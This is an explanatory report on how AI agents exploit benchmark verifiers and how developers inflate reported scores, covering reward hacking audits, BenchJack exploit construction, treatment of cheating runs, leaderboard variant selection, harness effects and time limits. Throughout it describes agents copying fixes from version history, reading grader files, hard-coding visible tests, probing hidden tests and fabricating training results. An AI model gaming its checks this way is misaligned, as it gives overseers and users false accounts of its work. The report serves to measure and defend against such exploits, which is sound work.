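When a verifier can be exploited, the split between real improvement and exploitation depends on how much effort each takes. Suppose that raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% takes 10 hours of real work, the next ten points take 20 hours, and the next ten take 40. Suppose also that someone could gain ten points by spending 25 hours learning to exploit a flaw in the verifier. Real work is faster up to 70%, and exploiting the flaw is faster after that. If a repair raises the time needed for the exploit to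 60 hours, real work stays faster up to 80%. A benchmark is therefore most vulnerable when further real gains take a lot of work. More capable agents find both real improvements and exploits more easily, and it isn't clear which becomes easier faster. Wang and Huang's first conjecture is, in effect, that exploits do.

Held-out tasks can reveal some of the divergence between score and goal during optimization. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) evolves teams of agents to score well on benchmarks, treats their rising scores as suspect, and reports performance on tasks not used in selection. If the score on the selection tasks keeps rising while the held-out score levels off, the agents are probably overfitting to the selection tasks. But a flawed verifier, or a quality the score leaves out, affects both sets equally, so both scores can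 rise while performance on the goal gets worse. To detect that, the evaluator has to measure the goal some other way, as Peng and colleagues did when they had quality experts read the agents' reports.

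## How agents exploit scoring, and how exploited runs are counted

An exploit is an action that raises the score without doing the intended work. An exploit that the agent itself finds is an example of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Agents have many opportunities to find exploits because they can run code, open files and sometimes search the web. Most recorded exploits involve reading the answers, altering or probing the verifier, writing code that works only for the visible tests, or using gaps in the instructions.

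The simplest exploit is reading the answers. Coding benchmarks often use real bugs that somebody has already fixed, and the agent may still be able to find the fix. IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' version history (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*). Models with web access can also look up benchmark answers online. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Scale AI caught models doing this, and their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked Hugging Face, the site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

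Some agents edit the tests or the scoring code, and others probe the verifier to learn what it checks. METR saw that GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

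Special-casing means writing a solution that works on the visible tests and little else. In seven runs of OWE-Bench's MicroPython task, Gemini 4 Argon hard-coded fast routes for functions that appeared in the practice programs. In a Terminal-Bench task, the agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer and had to derive the rest from an image. It invented a constant that made its answer begin with those six characters.

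It is harder to judge an agent that exploits a gap in the instructions, because it may not have broken any rule. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, constructed a case in which an agent had to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639 instead of 0.018, although it had learned nothing about causes.

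The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, defines cheating as solving a task in a way the evaluator did not intend, even if no rule forbade it and the agent could not have known the evaluator's intent. This definition is sensible for deciding whether a score is meaningful, but it is a poor basis for blaming the agent. The center treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue. It also points out that exploits make comparisons unfair, because a model that sticks to the intended task may score lower than one that does not.

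### BenchJack and what agents could exploit

Wang and colleagues built a tool called BenchJack that looks for exploits in a benchmark before any agent is evaluated on it. BenchJack directs a coding agent to map how the benchmark runs and scores submissions, scan it for eight classes of flaw, and build a working exploit. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to an agent during a real evaluation.

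BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and WebArena, a test of web navigation. Its exploits got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task accounted for most of the inflated scores. These flaws typically arose because the agent and the verifier shared an environment, or because the verifier relied on output that the agent could change.

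Some of the 219 flaws are harmless on their own, so the total is a poor measure of how bad a benchmark is. BenchJack also has an advantage over an ordinary agent because it can study the benchmark's code, including the scoring, and its only task is to find an exploit. Its results show how an agent could exploit these benchmarks, but published scores may still have been earned without exploits.

In their auditing method, HackDetect, Shao and colleagues distinguish between a shortcut being available, an agent using it, and the score being wrong. A benchmark may expose an answer file that no agent opens. An agent may also open the file but submit something unrelated to it, in which case the score is still valid. A score can also be wrong without any exploit. In one of their cases, the verifier gave full marks to an empty submission. To measure how much a shortcut raises an agent's score, they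 subtract the score the agent gets without it from the score it gets with it. In five cases where they could make this comparison, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a 0-to-1 scale. These cases were selected, so they show how large the effect can be but not how large it usually is.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how often agents take a shortcut when an honest solution exists. The tasks cover data processing, log analysis, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. The instructions don't mention cheating. Thaman left scoring scripts and related files where the agent could find them, as many public benchmarks do. He logged every command.

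In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 found a file that already listed them and copied the list. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It made up plausible results and submitted an empty model file.

Exploit rates for the 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its score, while V3's relied mainly on examples. We would expect this gap if training on a score teaches models to exploit it, but the two models' later training may differ in other ways that matter.

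A model that never exploits the scoring on these tasks may still do so on harder ones. Thaman made versions with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, reaching 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. Sonnet's increase could be chance, but an increase in every model is hard to explain by chance. In chains of tasks, the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent can't check itself. Agents seem to exploit more when honest work is harder or less certain to succeed.

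The benchmark's results are limited to models from 2024 and 2025, each of which attempted only 40 separate task instances and 35 chains. The detector follows fixed rules, so it can miss new kinds of exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, in which the agent had listed a folder's contents but not used them.

### How often agents exploit ordinary benchmarks

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs from five existing benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if it doesn't reflect the skill the task is meant to test. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the record shows how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. For example, they counted a pass as unearned but not a violation when an agent wrote seven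 working tests in the wrong file and the verifier passed it anyway.

On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, the share of passed tasks with a violation changed dramatically from model to model:

| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

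Most of the late drop came from agents no longer copying fixes out of version history. Access to the history and the web differed between the evaluations, so the newest models may have had fewer chances to copy. Luo and colleagues therefore do not attribute the drop to better training.

Actual exploits can be much rarer than possible ones. BenchJack could exploit nearly every task in Terminal-Bench, but seven recent models had violations on only 0% to 13% of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks they passed.

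The rate was lower still in OWE-Bench, where 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%) contained exploit attempts. AI reviewers read every run, and Cole and colleagues checked every counted case by hand. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate of any model, at 5.3%. Only eight attempts earned any reward. Setting those eight scores to zero lowered no model's mean by more than 0.13 points and did not change the leaderboard order.

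The design of OWE-Bench probably explains part of the difference. Its verifier is isolated from the agent, so tampering never raised a score. All seven of Argon's attempts to hard-code MicroPython functions failed on the hidden cases. The frozen copy of the web predated the tasks' release, so it contained no published solutions. But these measures mainly stop exploits from raising scores, and Cole and colleagues also count failed attempts, so the measures can lower the attempt rate only if agents decide against an exploit before trying it.

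The definition matters as well. Cole and colleagues count an attempt only if the agent's commands themselves show its purpose. They left out 11 borderline cases and recorded ambiguous uses of the instructions separately. The published rates therefore measure quite different things:

| Audit | Rate | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWE-Bench | 1.3% | All runs | Commands that show an attempt to raise the score without doing the work |
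| Reward Hacking Benchmark | 0% to 13.9%, by model | Graded steps and chains | Any event on a fixed list, such as reading the grader's files |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0% to 73%, by model | Tasks the model passed | Evidence of method, intent and relevance to the grade |
| HackDetect | 0% to 67%, by benchmark | Audited runs, some preselected as suspicious | A score the agent's work doesn't support, whatever its intent |

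Even under a single definition of an exploit, a model's exploit rate can vary widely between benchmarks. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier METR audit that found exploits in 30.4% of o3's runs on RE-Bench but only 0.7% on HCAST, another of METR's task sets. One possible reason is that agents could see the scoring function on RE-Bench. An exploit rate is therefore not a fixed trait of a model.

### What is an exploited run worth?

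After finding the exploited runs, the evaluator has to decide how to score them. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

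| Cheating runs count as | Estimated horizon | What this assumes about those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | Without cheating, the agent would have failed |
| Missing data | 71 hours | Without cheating, it would have done as well as in its other runs at tasks of that length |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Without cheating, it would have succeeded |

A simpler example shows what is going on. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, with 50 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 20 exploits. Let q be the chance that it would have succeeded honestly in a run where it used an exploit. Its true success rate is then

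(50 + 20q) / 100.

The score is 50% if exploited runs count as failures (q = 0) and 70% if they count as successes (q = 1). Dropping them gives 50/80, or 62.5%, which is right only if q is also 62.5%.

Dropping exploited runs can bias an agent's score, because agents don't cheat at random. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable shortcuts in text-based games and found that most models used them more often as the games got harder. The win rate they report for each model excludes the games it exploited. Suppose an agent can win five easy games without cheating but none of five hard ones. If it cheats in all the hard games and the evaluator drops them, its win rate rises from 50% to 100%.

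METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. The lowest value has a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours, and it would also be too high if some cheating went undetected. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the 71-hour value has an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The highest value is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

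The best way to estimate q is to remove the shortcut and run the agent again. Luo and colleagues did this for a task where three models had copied a published description of a robot instead of reconstructing it. With web access blocked, the models passed once in nine attempts, so counting the original runs as failures would have been nearly right.

On SWE-bench Pro, the same rule looks too harsh. Claude Fable 5 had violations on 36 of the tasks it passed. Fable 5.1 also passed 24 of those 36 tasks and had violations on only four tasks in total, so it passed at least 20 of the 24 without a confirmed violation. This suggests that agents sometimes exploit tasks they could have solved, though it doesn't establish what Fable 5 could have done, because Fable 5.1 is a different model.

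No single rule for counting exploited runs suits every purpose. A company that wants honest work should count them as failures, because an exploited run gives it nothing useful. A safety team that wants an upper limit on a model's ability has reason to look at the highest of the three scores too. If an evaluator publishes only one of the three, readers can't tell how much the result depends on the counting rule.

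OWE-Bench and PostTrainBench both replace the score of a cheating run. In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues set the score to zero if an intentional exploit reached the files they graded. Cole and colleagues say that PostTrainBench, in which agents train a language model further, assigns a run flagged by its AI judge the score of the base model, the one the agent started with. Both rules therefore give a cheating run the score of its starting point, because a zero in OWE-Bench is the score for leaving the starting solution unchanged. On a raw scale, setting scores to zero would have a different effect. If the base model answers 30% of questions correctly, a flagged run gets 30% under PostTrainBench's rule but would get 0% under a rule that sets raw scores to zero.

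Both rules score an exploited run as if the agent would have made no progress honestly, so they can underestimate its ability. They are also weak deterrents, because an agent that would otherwise make no progress scores no worse if it tries an exploit and is caught.

### Overfitting without cheating

An agent can score much higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones without cheating. On the 21 OWE-Bench tasks where Cole and colleagues could score both sets of cases, agents scored 18 points higher on the provided ones. The gap was 10 to 22 points for most models, but 35 for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if the benchmark had ranked models on the provided cases.

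In one task, agents write a program that turns technical drawings into three-dimensional parts. Argon's best attempt rebuilt two of the example parts perfectly. On hidden parts of the same kinds, it scored 0.14 and 0.00, because the program missed details that the examples didn't include. An honest engineer with too few test cases might make the same sort of mistake, so submitting such a program is not an exploit.

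Some of the gap is by design, because in two tasks the hidden cases come from different machines or regions than the provided ones. Without these two tasks, the average gap is 12 points. The gap was also smaller, at 10.6 points, on tasks where the provided and hidden cases were drawn in the same way. Even on those tasks, agents noticed little of the problem. When Cole and colleagues asked the models to predict their hidden scores, the predictions were too high by 21 points on average.

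More checking didn't help when Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour on finished work. In some runs, they also told agents to keep the original unless a change tested better. Agents given this instruction kept the original in 18% of runs, compared with 3% without it, but their hidden scores were no higher. The agents were checking against the same provided cases that had misled them.

Overfitting can be hard to distinguish from cheating. On the MicroPython task, Cole and colleagues count Argon's hard-coded functions as exploit attempts, but they discuss GPT-6.1 Sol's shortcuts for the practice programs as a failure to prepare for other cases. The distinction hardly affects the score, because both lose points on the hidden cases, but it matters when judging whether the agent can be trusted.

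### Defences and what they cost

Separate grading is the best protection against tampering. Thaman combined protected scoring files with stricter checks, randomized intermediate results and restricted file access. On the benchmark tested, these measures together cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and lowered the success rate only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

Separation is much harder to add after a benchmark is built. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the flaws that BenchJack had found. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when they ran it again. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. These four already had a sounder design than the others, and three rounds of patches brought the share below 10% on each, with WebArena and OSWorld at zero. BenchJack found no more exploits in those two,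 but a stronger attacker might.

Restricting access can also take away legitimate tools. An engineer would normally search the web, so an agent that can't do so faces a different and often harder job. OWE-Bench's frozen copy of the web is a reasonable compromise, but someone has to maintain it and make sure it predates the tasks' release.

Hidden test cases catch special-casing and overfitting. They don't catch an agent that finds the general solution online. The designer also has to write the additional cases, keep them secret, and keep them within what the instructions ask for, or the verifier will reject valid work. An agent that can submit repeatedly and see its hidden score can gradually learn what the cases contain. OWE-Bench therefore gives no feedback from them, so honest agents can't find out whether their work generalizes.

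Exploit trials before release can reveal problems while they are still easy to fix. For every OWE-Bench task, Cole and colleagues told agents to get a high score without doing the intended work, and in some trials gave them the verifier's source code. These trials require extra runs and reviewers' time, and they reveal only problems that current agents can find.

An evaluator who patches an exploit needs to test the patch with fresh runs, as well as by repeating the exploit. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task in which an agent had read protected material in the version history. A patch blocked that route, and repeating the agent's original commands no longer worked. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. Fresh runs also show whether an honest agent can still solve the task. Luo and colleagues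 followed only three repairs this way, so we don't know how often patches fail like this.

Reading transcripts can reveal exploits that nobody anticipated, but it is slow for people and unreliable for AI judges. On 53 hand-labeled runs, Shao and colleagues' judge found 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied its answer from a source, and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine solutions. A judge also can't rely on agents to explain their exploits. Among models that show their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits.

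Transcripts also become less useful if developers train models to produce innocent-looking ones. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI doesn't train against the model's written reasoning, because doing so would pressure the model to hide its intentions. METR was even somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. A later model that showed far less misconduct might have improved, or might have learned to avoid detection.

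Clearer instructions are the easiest defence, but they don't work well alone. Roth and colleagues gave five models either the plain rules of a game, an instruction to follow the rules strictly, or an explicit ban on hacking. The exploit rate fell with each step but didn't reach zero. An explicit ban makes it easier to tell deliberate cheating from a misunderstanding, but the evaluator then learns less about what the agent would do for a user who didn't think to forbid exploits.

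## How developers' choices raise reported scores

Even when an agent does the intended work and breaks no rule, its developer can raise the reported score by choosing how many versions of the agent to test, which harness to use, which benchmarks to report, and how closely to prepare for a test with a known format. The published score can be well above what a single test, chosen in advance, would give.

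### The best of many variants

Suppose a developer tests N variants that all have the same true quality q, and publishes only the highest score. Each score contains a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If Φ(x) is the chance that one standard normal draw is below x, the chance that all N draws are below x is Φ(x)^N. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, and its average is

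e_N = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density. The published score is therefore q + e_N σ on average.

| Variants tested (N) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected boost (e_N), in standard deviations | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

If scores have a standard error of 3 points, the best of ten equally good variants scores 4.6 points too high on average. On average, it would therefore outscore a single submission that is really 4 points better. If the variants differ in quality, selection also tends to find a better one. When the real differences are as large as the errors, the shrinkage formula given earlier implies that half of the winner's margin over the average variant is real.

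In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice at Chatbot Arena, LMArena's leaderboard, which ranks models by votes on anonymous answers. They used data from two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. In 5,800 battles that they collected from the site between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google, but none from academic labs. Developers did not have to publish the private results. According to the conference version of the paper, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

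To test how much a developer could gain by publishing only its best score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. It is noise, but a developer who can publish only the higher score still benefits from it. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and picking the better of two copies adds about 6 points on average. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that probably reflects some real difference.

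The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. The summary of Singh and colleagues' paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena replies that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of variance, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Dividing each gain by e_N gives the standard deviation of scores it assumes. For the simulated gains, this is 65 and 27 points, far more than the 11 points of error in the experiment, so most of those gains would have to come from real differences between variants. LMArena's figure implies an error of about 5 points, which is plausible with that many votes, so its estimate is closer to the evidence on how much luck alone raises scores.

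LMArena also argues that helping developers find their best model is good. That is fair as long as every developer has the same opportunity, which is also disputed. LMArena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone, and that in 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, which employs many of the paper's authors and has models on the leaderboard.

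LMArena has since changed its rules. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in September, a score based on votes from before a model's release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. After the company shortened its name to Arena, it published *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which lets developers list a model shortly before its release if they confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private variants and lets developers withdraw them.

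If the old votes still count, new votes only gradually remove the boost that a variant got from luck. With 2,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, about half of that boost would remain. New votes don't remove real gains from choosing the variant that Arena's voters like best.

### One model, two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two sets of scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games that scores agents by how few actions they need. The scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

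| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harnesses differ in how much context they keep. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model doesn't have to work out the game again at every move. Changing the harness affected scores more than changing the reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each,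 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

OpenAI had argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both behaviors raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that a test without the changed settings doesn't measure what customers get, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, use them.

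ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it gives them all the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future general intelligence should solve the games without extra help. A harness can contain a lot of its designer's own work. The news site The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Astra's adapter instead uses general features that any developer can turn on.

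Both figures are therefore legitimate, but they suit different uses. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing Astra with a model tested on the Standard harness. The 99.9% figure is more useful to a company that plans to use OpenAI's context features, at least for tasks that resemble these games. It is a mistake to compare a figure from one harness with a figure from the other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, did this when they set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

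Using one harness for every model makes the conditions equal, but it can still favor the models that happen to suit it. Zhang and colleagues tested several models with four harnesses and found that the best harness depended on the model and the benchmark. Some gaps between harnesses shrink when agents have more time, so a comparison should also state the time limit.

Each headline score for Astra is also the best of six effort levels. On the Standard harness this hardly matters, because scores mostly rise with effort and a user could choose the maximum. On the Provider Adapter, the "high" setting scored 1.3 points higher than "max", but the difference could easily be luck because ARC Prize uses a single run. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, matching ARC Prize's run at maximum effort, while the published version gave 99.99%. OpenAI said that such adjustments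 before publication are normal.

### Leaving out weak results

Choosing which benchmarks to report works like choosing among variants. Suppose two agents are equally good on average, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5 points across benchmarks. If one developer runs 20 benchmarks and reports the five most favorable, its agent will appear to lead by about 6 points.

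According to TNW, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor on the version of its index in use at launch. Astra had improved on some of the component tests and got worse on others. A developer could make a model with results like these look like a large advance by reporting only the tests on which it improved.

An aggregate score has to deal with the gaps this leaves. In the three-agent example, suppose that A's developer doesn't report task 3, on which A scored 0.10. The mean then depends on how the evaluator handles the missing score:

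| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete results | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Average whatever is reported | 0.925 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Use only tasks that everyone reported | 0.925 | 0.600 | 0.825 |
| Fill the gap with 0 | 0.617 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Fill the gap with the other agents' mean | 0.742 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Fill the gap with a fitted prediction | 0.813 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Averaging the reported scores rewards A for omitting its weak result. Using only the shared tasks still rewards A, and also puts C well ahead of B, because it excludes the task on which B does best relative to the others. Filling in a plausible value for the missing score (imputation) reduces the reward, but removes it only if the value is low enough.

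The prediction comes from a fitted model in which a score is the sum of an agent's ability and a task's easiness. On tasks 1 and 2, A beats the average of the other agents by 0.2125. The other agents average 0.375 on task 3, so the model predicts 0.59 for A, nearly six times its true score. The more elaborate model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index has the same weakness.

Rank-based methods don't solve this either. With complete results, C has the highest mean win rate, 0.67 to A's 0.50. Without A's score on task 3, A wins three of its four remaining comparisons and C wins three of five, so A leads 0.75 to 0.60. The Bradley–Terry model can also handle missing comparisons, but, as Singh and colleagues stress, it assumes the available ones are an unbiased sample.

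Scoring a missing result as zero removes the incentive to omit a bad result, since no reported score could be lower. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as incorrect. But a zero is unfair when a result is missing for an innocent reason. For example, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) leaves the ARC-AGI-3 score at maximum effort blank because the testing window was too short.

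Reporting the range of possible values is often better. A's mean lies between 0.617 and 0.950, depending on whether it scored 0 or 1 on task 3. Even the lower figure is above 0.60, so A ranks first either way, and only the size of its lead is unknown. If the leader could change within the range, the evaluator would have to obtain the missing result or leave the ranking undecided. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by basing their summaries on a balanced panel, in which every model runs in every harness on every included benchmark.

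### Tuning to a known test

A developer can also train an agent for a particular test without seeing its hidden tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of 87.5% on an earlier ARC benchmark for a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on 75% of the public training set. That set exists for training, so OpenAI broke no rule. But ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had contributed to the score.

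The cause of a higher score is harder to establish when a developer says nothing about how it trained its model. When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best models scored below 1%. Four months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder considers targeted training a plausible factor and notes that independent tests suggest narrower gains, but neither point proves that targeted training raised the score.

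Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such tuning by training versions of a model with the same training budget but different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena rankings, but a correlation among existing models may not hold for a model trained on the test's own kind of data. Testing private variants adds to a developer's advantage because the developer also receives the prompts that users send to those variants.

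Meta went further and entered a model tuned for the leaderboard. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the publicly available version to the leaderboard and changed its policy. The experimental version's score was for a different model from the one people could download, though it may have been accurate.

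### What the remedies can fix

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of submissions | Gives developers a similar boost from luck | Unlimited testing in private |
| Disclosure of all variants | Lets readers estimate the boost and correct for it | Variants tested only in-house |
| Independent run of the chosen variant | Replaces the lucky score with a new one | Real gains from tuning to the test |
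| Harness registered in advance | Stops developers choosing a harness by its result | Harnesses tuned before registration |

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result, including those of private variants, and allowing each developer perhaps three variants at a time. Limiting a developer to three variants in total would cut the expected boost from 2.00 standard deviations, the figure for 27 variants, to 0.85. A limit on simultaneous tests is weaker, because the developer can test three more the following month. Publishing every result also has a drawback, because it would reveal unreleased products, and LMArena publishes results only for publicly available models.

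The best protection against luck is an independent run on new tasks or votes after the developer has selected a variant, with the new score replacing the old one. This works even when nobody knows how many variants the developer tried. Tuning is harder to detect. ARC Prize monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, which can reveal that a model has memorized the public ones. The gap would not reveal training on thousands of similar games, because that would raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged.

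Registration should cover the effort level, the number of runs and the list of benchmarks as well as the harness. Developers should be able to enter their own harness alongside the shared one, with the two results labelled separately, as ARC Prize now does. ARC Prize also refuses to serve as a development tool, publishes within 30 days of a model's release and explains any effort level it omits. Naming the effort level beforehand is free, unlike repeating Astra's best run on the Standard harness, which would cost about $26,000.

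## How a time limit changes scores and rankings

A time limit affects an agent's score in two ways. It stops unfinished runs, so the verifier grades whatever the agent has done by then. It also changes how the agent plans, because an agent told it has one hour may attempt different work from one told it has ten. This change in planning can lower the score even if the agent never runs out of time.

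The tasks in OWE-Bench have limits of 4 to 18 hours, with a median of 8. Cole and colleagues also ran six models at shorter limits, starting from 1/128 of each task's limit and doubling it at each step. For an eight-hour task, the shortest limit was just under four minutes. Each model made four attempts per task at every shorter limit, and nothing changed except the limit and the time stated in the instructions. These are the mean scores (%) at six of the eight limits:

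| Model | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 |

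Astra leads at every limit up to an eighth of the full limit, except for a tie with Sol at 1/32. Fable catches up with Astra at a quarter and is 10 points ahead at the full limit. Lower in the ranking, Sol beats Opus by 12 points at an eighth but trails it by 0.4 points at the full limit.

For the two GPT models, each doubling of the limit adds roughly 5 points. For the Claude models, the gain grows from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. The last doubling added 11.1 points for Fable (95% interval 7.4 to 15.2) and 5.6 for Astra (2.9 to 8.4). Even with a steady gain per doubling, each extra hour adds fewer points, since going from two hours to four takes two extra hours and going from four to eight takes four. But all four models were still improving at the full limit, so a longer limit might well widen Fable's lead.

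Part of the difference comes from how the models use their time. Astra and Sol work almost to the end of every limit. They start about a third of their commands in the background, so they can keep working while a slow job runs. Fable and Opus do this about half as often, and at the longer limits they spend around half their time waiting for commands to finish. They also end their runs early, Fable after 82% to 88% of the time limit and Opus after 60% to 75%.

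A cap on tokens or money instead of time would change which model leads. Astra has the highest score at every token count its runs reach, and Fable overtakes it only by using more tokens (211 million per attempt at the full time limit, compared with Astra's 89 million). By cost, Sol scores highest from about $0.33 to about $50 per attempt, and DeepSeek scores highest below about $0.33.

### Limits that no run reaches

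A time limit can substantially affect Opus's score even when it stops almost no runs. At the seven shorter limits, at most 1% of Opus's runs ran out of time, yet its score rose steadily with the limit. Cole and colleagues tested this on the aircraft-design task by changing only the time limit and the time stated in the instructions. Opus scored 14.3 points higher (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7) with eight hours than with four. No run reached its limit, and 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours.

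The transcripts suggest that this happened because Opus did less work between test flights when it believed it had less time. Agents on this task get twelve test flights. Opus used all twelve every time and usually submitted its design within 20 minutes of the last one. It made its last flight after a median of 79 minutes with an eight-hour limit and 51 minutes with a four-hour limit, so it had hours to spare in both cases.

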